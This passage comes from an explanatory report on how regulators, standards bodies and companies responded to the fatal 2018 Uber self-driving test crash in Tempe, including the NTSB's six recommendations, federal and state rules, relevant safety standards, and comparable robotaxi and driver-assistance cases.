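The lower speed limit probably did as much for pedestrians as any of the software changes. Suppose the new software recognised an emergency as late as the old one did, 1.2 seconds before impact. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), the car would be 13.4 metres away. With the new jerk limit and the old cap of 7 m/s², which the NTSB does not report Uber changing, the car takes 0.35 seconds to reach full braking and covers 3.8 metres in that time. It then needs another 7.1 metres to stop:

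3.8 + 7.1 = 10.9 metres

At 25 mph, the car would stop about 2.5 metres short, or just short if the brakes took 0.2 seconds to respond. At the Tempe car's 43 mph, the same late braking would still have ended in a collision at 23 to 28 mph. The 25 mph loop was therefore itself a safeguard, and it did not rely on anyone's attention or on a correct prediction. It was also a very limited test. At that speed, a car completes the one-mile circuit in under two and a half minutes, so an operator could go round about 50 times before the compulsory break. The operator would probably get bored, though boredom is much less dangerous at 25 mph than at 43 mph.

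How much the new camera would have helped Rafaela Vasquez depends on what "several seconds" means. Her last glance down began about 6 seconds before impact. A driver could still have stopped by braking fully about 1.1 seconds before impact, so the time left after a chime would have been:

| Chime after looking away for | Time before impact | Time left to look up and brake fully |
|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | 3 seconds | 1.9 seconds |
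| 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1 second | None |

An alarm after three seconds of looking away might have saved Elaine Herzberg, but one set to five seconds would have sounded just as Vasquez looked up anyway. The alert to the supervisor might have mattered more, because Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds on her first lap, about 23 minutes before the crash, and a supervisor who saw the alert promptly could have called her in.

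In the NTSB's view, the changes in oversight "begin" to address the problems it had found. It saw the most long-term promise in the reorganisation, because Uber ATG had made its safety and training staff independent of the teams developing and testing the software. The company was also building a safety management system (SMS), a routine borrowed from aviation in which the whole organisation sets safety policies, looks for risks, checks that its precautions work, and trains people to use them. Of these, Uber ATG had most clearly lacked the checks in Tempe.

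### From Uber to Aurora

In December 2020, Uber agreed to transfer its reformed self-driving division, Uber ATG, to Aurora, a rival developer, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. This ended Uber's attempt to build its own self-driving cars.

The NTSB had asked Uber ATG to finish its safety management system. In a June 2021 interview published by Aurora (2021), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt discussed the agency's recent decision to close that recommendation with the rating "Exceeds Recommended Action", which only five other highway recommendations had earned since 2010. He credited Uber ATG with learning from its mistakes, setting up the system and promoting such systems to the rest of the industry.

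This is strong praise from an agency that had blamed the same company's safety culture 19 months earlier. But Uber ATG had told investigators in May 2019 that full implementation would take four to five years, so the rating came well before the work was due to be finished. The division also belonged to a different company by the time of the rating, with different management and safety staff, so the rating is better evidence of what Uber ATG did in 2019 and 2020 than of what continued after the sale.

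Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), which covers its self-driving freight trucks, has separate sections on redundancy, its safety management system and vehicle operators, and presents the whole as a safety case. The NTSB had criticised Uber ATG on those subjects. Aurora had since bought that division, but a developer of heavy trucks had reason to cover them anyway.

### Six recommendations and who acted on them

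The recommendation to Uber ATG was one of six that the NTSB sent in letters on 11 December 2019, asking for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2019). The other recipients were NHTSA, the state of Arizona, and the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles.

| Number | Recipient | Request | Latest known status |
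|---|---|---|---|
| H-19-47 | NHTSA | Require anyone testing an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment | Open; response unacceptable |
| H-19-48 | NHTSA | Evaluate those assessments, including how testers monitor operators | Open; response unacceptable |
| H-19-49 | Arizona | Require an application with a plan for crash risks and inattentive operators | Open; no response by February 2021 |
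| H-19-50 | Arizona | Have experts evaluate each application before granting a permit | Open; no response by February 2021 |
| H-19-51 | AAMVA | Tell the states about the crash and urge them to do what the NTSB asked of Arizona | Closed in December 2020; action acceptable |
| H-19-52 | Uber ATG | Complete its safety management system | Closed; exceeded the request |

The ratings for NHTSA and Arizona come from a letter that NTSB (2021) sent to federal regulators. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, a web page that the agency updated after September 2024, lists only the requests to AAMVA and Uber ATG as closed. It dates the Uber closure to 26 April 2024, but Sumwalt had already discussed the closure in 2021. The 2024 date fits the timetable Uber gave for finishing its safety management system, but it may be an error.

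The two recipients of NTSB recommendations that satisfied the board were a company that wanted to restore its reputation and an association that only had to pass on advice. The four recommendations that would have required other developers to show their plans to a government agency remained open.

James Owens, NHTSA's acting administrator, replied on 6 March 2020 and declined to require the self-assessments. The agency knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information "from a safety perspective" (NHTSA, 2020), and considered voluntary disclosure the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider once there was more agreement.

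This argument has some merit. The NTSB accepted that there was no standard measure of how well an ADS detects and classifies objects, and a regulator that approves a plan it can't properly evaluate may give the public false confidence. The Eno Center for Transportation, a policy research group, also points out that federal agencies such as NHTSA have to weigh the costs and benefits of a safety regulation, while the NTSB can make recommendations without doing so.

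But the lack of agreed measures is mainly a reason not to grade the technology, and it hardly justifies letting developers test without submitting a plan. A reviewer can check some parts of a plan without advanced measurement. For example, a reviewer could have asked Uber ATG how often it watched the operator video, whether the car's emergency braking was on, and what would happen if the operator looked away.

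At a Senate hearing soon after the NTSB published its findings, senators noted that close to 80 developers were testing on public roads but only 17 had submitted a voluntary assessment, according to the Eno Center. Uber had submitted its own in November 2018 and expanded it after the NTSB's criticism. Jason Levine of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told Transport Topics that a consumer-focused agency would have made such reports compulsory long ago. Sumwalt told the other companies, "You do not have to have the crash first," and urged them to adopt a safety management system voluntarily, TTNews reported.

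### What the federal government requires now

NHTSA's main requirement for automated vehicles is crash reporting. Its Standing General Order 2021-01, first issued in June 2021, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems or partial automation, which a driver must supervise at all times. The agency amended the order in 2025 and sought comments in 2026 on extending and modifying it. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports called mandatory reporting "essential" to the agency's work. AAMVA (2026) also submitted comments in May.

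Crash reporting would have shown regulators more of Uber's record, which included 37 crashes and incidents before the one that killed Herzberg. Reports might have prompted someone to ask why other drivers kept rear-ending its cars. But the order requires reports only after a crash, so a company can comply while its operators work alone and unmonitored.

The system also depends on companies knowing about crashes and describing them fully. In April 2026 letters, NTSB (2026) called manufacturers' awareness of reportable crashes involving partly automated cars "inadequate" and asked NHTSA to require equipment that automatically notifies the manufacturer of a crash. Cruise knew that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 but left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA. It agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty in a September 2024 consent order.

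Federal efforts to review testing before a crash happens have remained voluntary for developers. In 2020, NHTSA launched AV TEST, an online programme in which developers could describe where and how they were testing. The NTSB complained that participants largely ignored the guidelines and that their reports generally contained no technical or safety-relevant information.

In January 2025, NHTSA proposed a more substantial programme, AV STEP, which would give companies a route to operate vehicles with automated driving systems if they accepted federal review and reporting. In its comments that March, Auto Innovators (2025), the carmakers' trade association, asked NHTSA to offer participants preemption, so that federal rules would override conflicting state ones. The association accepted that states should still enforce traffic laws and handle vehicle registration and licensing.

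Carmakers reasonably object to meeting many different state rules, and states usually leave vehicle safety to NHTSA. In a supervised test, though, the vehicle's safety depends partly on its operator. If preemption stopped states from setting conditions for operators and the federal programme set no equivalent ones, a company could join a voluntary scheme and face less scrutiny of the safeguard that failed in Tempe.

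Collision avoidance is a partial exception to this voluntary approach. In April 2024, NHTSA adopted a standard that will require new cars to have automatic emergency braking that responds to pedestrians, with an original compliance date of September 2029. In March 2026, before the standard had taken effect, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy called it "simply unacceptable" that a US car could earn five stars for safety without any collision-prevention technology (NTSB, 2026). Uber's XC90 already had that technology, however, and requiring emergency braking in every car helps a test programme only if the braking stays on while the prototype software drives.

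### Arizona and Pennsylvania

After the crash, Arizona suspended only Uber ATG from testing. In October 2018, the governor set up an Institute of Automated Mobility to do research and recommend policy. But when the NTSB published its report 20 months after the crash, other developers could still test in the state as Uber ATG had, with one person in the car and no application. The NTSB considered the state's inaction on testing a failure to protect the public.

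Arizona's legislature put rules for automated vehicles into statute in 2021. It kept the distinction between vehicles with a licensed driver who can take over and vehicles without one. Uber had not needed to file paperwork because its test vehicles had such a driver, and the extra conditions, such as a written statement to the state, still apply only to vehicles without one. This makes sense if the driver is a reliable safeguard. The Tempe crash gave the state good reason to ask companies for evidence that the driver is reliable, as the NTSB's two open recommendations would require.

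Pennsylvania's transportation department published testing guidance in July 2018, four months after the crash. Members of the task force that wrote it told NTSB investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, applicants had to explain how they would deal with tired and inattentive operators. To test above 25 mph, they also needed either a second operator or enhanced training for a single one.

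The department could not make developers apply, but all six companies testing in the state did because they valued what was in effect the state's approval. The department accepted none of their first submissions and asked each company for more documents or an explanation. All six also used two operators, including Uber ATG, which didn't have to because of its 25 mph limit.

That is fairly good evidence that outside review can work before anyone has solved the problem of how to measure an ADS, which NHTSA had raised as an objection. It is weaker evidence that the review made testing safer, because the companies had seen what happened to Uber and might have used two operators anyway.

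### What the standards ask for

Four technical standards and guidance documents cover problems that the crash exposed. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and most of their ideas predate the crash.

**SAE J3018** covers the people who supervise prototypes. SAE International, an engineering association, published the first version in March 2015, three years before Herzberg died. According to the NTSB, it gave guidance on training and overseeing test operators, choosing routes, moving gradually to more complex roads, and deciding when the operator or the system should disengage. It did not set performance criteria or test procedures. SAE revised the document in 2019 and 2020, adding more detailed guidance on operators.

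The 2015 version of the standard reflects poorly on Uber ATG because it shows that overseeing test operators was a recognised part of the work before the company began having them work alone. It also predates the crash, so the crash can't have prompted the standard. The crash may have influenced the later revisions, since every company testing on public roads knew about it, but the timing alone can't establish that.

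**UL 4600** requires a developer to make a safety case for its autonomous vehicle and to keep measuring whether the assumptions in that case hold. If the case relies on operators watching the road, an obvious measure would be the share of time they spend doing so. UL, a safety-testing organisation, developed the standard with the engineering company Edge Case Research and published it in April 2020. A third edition followed in 2023.

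UL 4600 would not have directly filled the gap in Tempe. The NTSB noted in 2019 that the standard focused on finished vehicles with high automation, and did not expect it to give comprehensive guidance on testing prototypes. A developer could still apply its method, the safety case, to a supervised test, as Philip Koopman and Osyk had proposed. Koopman, who had studied the crash closely, was also the principal author of UL 4600. But safety cases were already common in industries such as nuclear power and railways, so there was reason to write the standard even without the crash.

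**ISO 21448** covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, or when people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Ordinary functional safety deals with malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a computer that crashes. Engineers applying ISO 21448 look for conditions that could expose a weakness in the design, test them, and try to reduce the number of dangerous situations they don't yet know about.

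The Tempe crash fits this description well. The sensors reported no faults, and the software followed its rules when it discarded Herzberg's tracking history and suppressed braking. The triggering condition was a person walking a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. Such an analysis should have examined what the car would do if its label for such a person kept changing, and whether an operator might look at a phone.

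ISO published a preliminary version of its standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) in January 2019 and the full standard in 2022. Engineers had started work on it before the crash, partly because driver-assistance systems had the same problem, so the timing is mostly a coincidence. The NTSB made the connection to Tempe later, in its 2021 response to an NHTSA proposal for a federal safety framework that discussed SOTIF. It cited the crash as a case of a person not properly supervising automation and urged NHTSA to include monitoring of the user in any framework.

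**ISO/IEC TR 5469**, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in safety-related systems, from factories to vehicles. Among other arrangements, it discusses the checker pattern, in which conventional software keeps equipment safe while a learned component controls it. It is a technical report, so it gives information and sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has a part for requirements. Of the four documents, TR 5469 has the least apparent connection to the Tempe crash, and engineers were building simple monitors for complicated controllers long before 2018.

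Pennsylvania's guidance is the clearest case of influence, because its writers acknowledged it. The standards are weaker evidence of influence, but they suggest that Uber's problems were of a familiar kind. A company that had followed the 2015 guidance on overseeing operators, and had asked the questions later covered by ISO 21448, would have had a good chance of noticing the gaps before the crash.

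### The same safeguards in other vehicles

An earlier crash exposed a different weakness in relying on a human backup. In November 2017, four months before the Tempe crash, a truck and a slow automated shuttle collided in Las Vegas on the shuttle's first day of carrying passengers. The company operating the shuttle had assured NHTSA that a trained attendant would always be able to take control, but the NTSB found that the attendant, though paying attention, could not easily reach the manual controller. In Tempe, Vasquez had full control of her car but wasn't watching the road. Both companies counted on a person as a backup but provided only part of what that person needed.

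When Tesla's robotaxi service began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it initially placed an employee in the front passenger seat instead of behind the wheel. The employee could watch the road and intervene in some ways, but had no brake pedal. The arrangement therefore relied more on the software to handle sudden hazards than Uber's did, and a monitor's value depends on how quickly they can stop the car with the available controls.

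Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco had no human supervisor aboard, which removed the problem of the bored operator. After the collision, Cruise relied on the car to pull over automatically. This is usually sensible, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard, but it still depended on the car's software correctly identifying what it had hit.

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with an automated driving system struck a nine-year-old in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. The child was crossing midblock, as the pedestrian in Tempe had been. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* listed the case as open in April 2026, with no finding on the cause. Midblock crossings were still a problem after eight years of better software, but the collision alone does not show that a safeguard failed, because a child can step out too late for any car to stop.

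The closest parallel to Uber's arrangement is in cars sold to the public. In March 2026, the NTSB completed its investigation of fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which vehicles using hands-free partial automation hit stationary vehicles. In follow-up letters, it asked Ford to require automatic emergency braking to be on whenever its BlueCruise system is driving. The request implies that a driver could use BlueCruise with the braking off. If so, a distracted driver could again be without a factory safeguard, although a Ford driver is legally driving and is not an employee hired to watch a prototype.

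The NTSB also asked Ford and NHTSA for driver monitoring that warns drivers who take many short glances away from the road over a long period. This would address a weakness in the chime that Uber adopted. In roughly the last three minutes before the Tempe crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and 16 of those glances lasted less than three seconds. A system that reacts only to a single long look would not have responded to any of those 16, even though together they showed that she was not doing her job.

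The proposed federal requirement would apply to new passenger cars with partial automation, not to prototypes like Uber's that are designed to do all the driving themselves. Unless NHTSA or the states write a matching rule for test vehicles, distraction monitoring could be legally required for ordinary drivers but left to the employer's choice for professional test operators.
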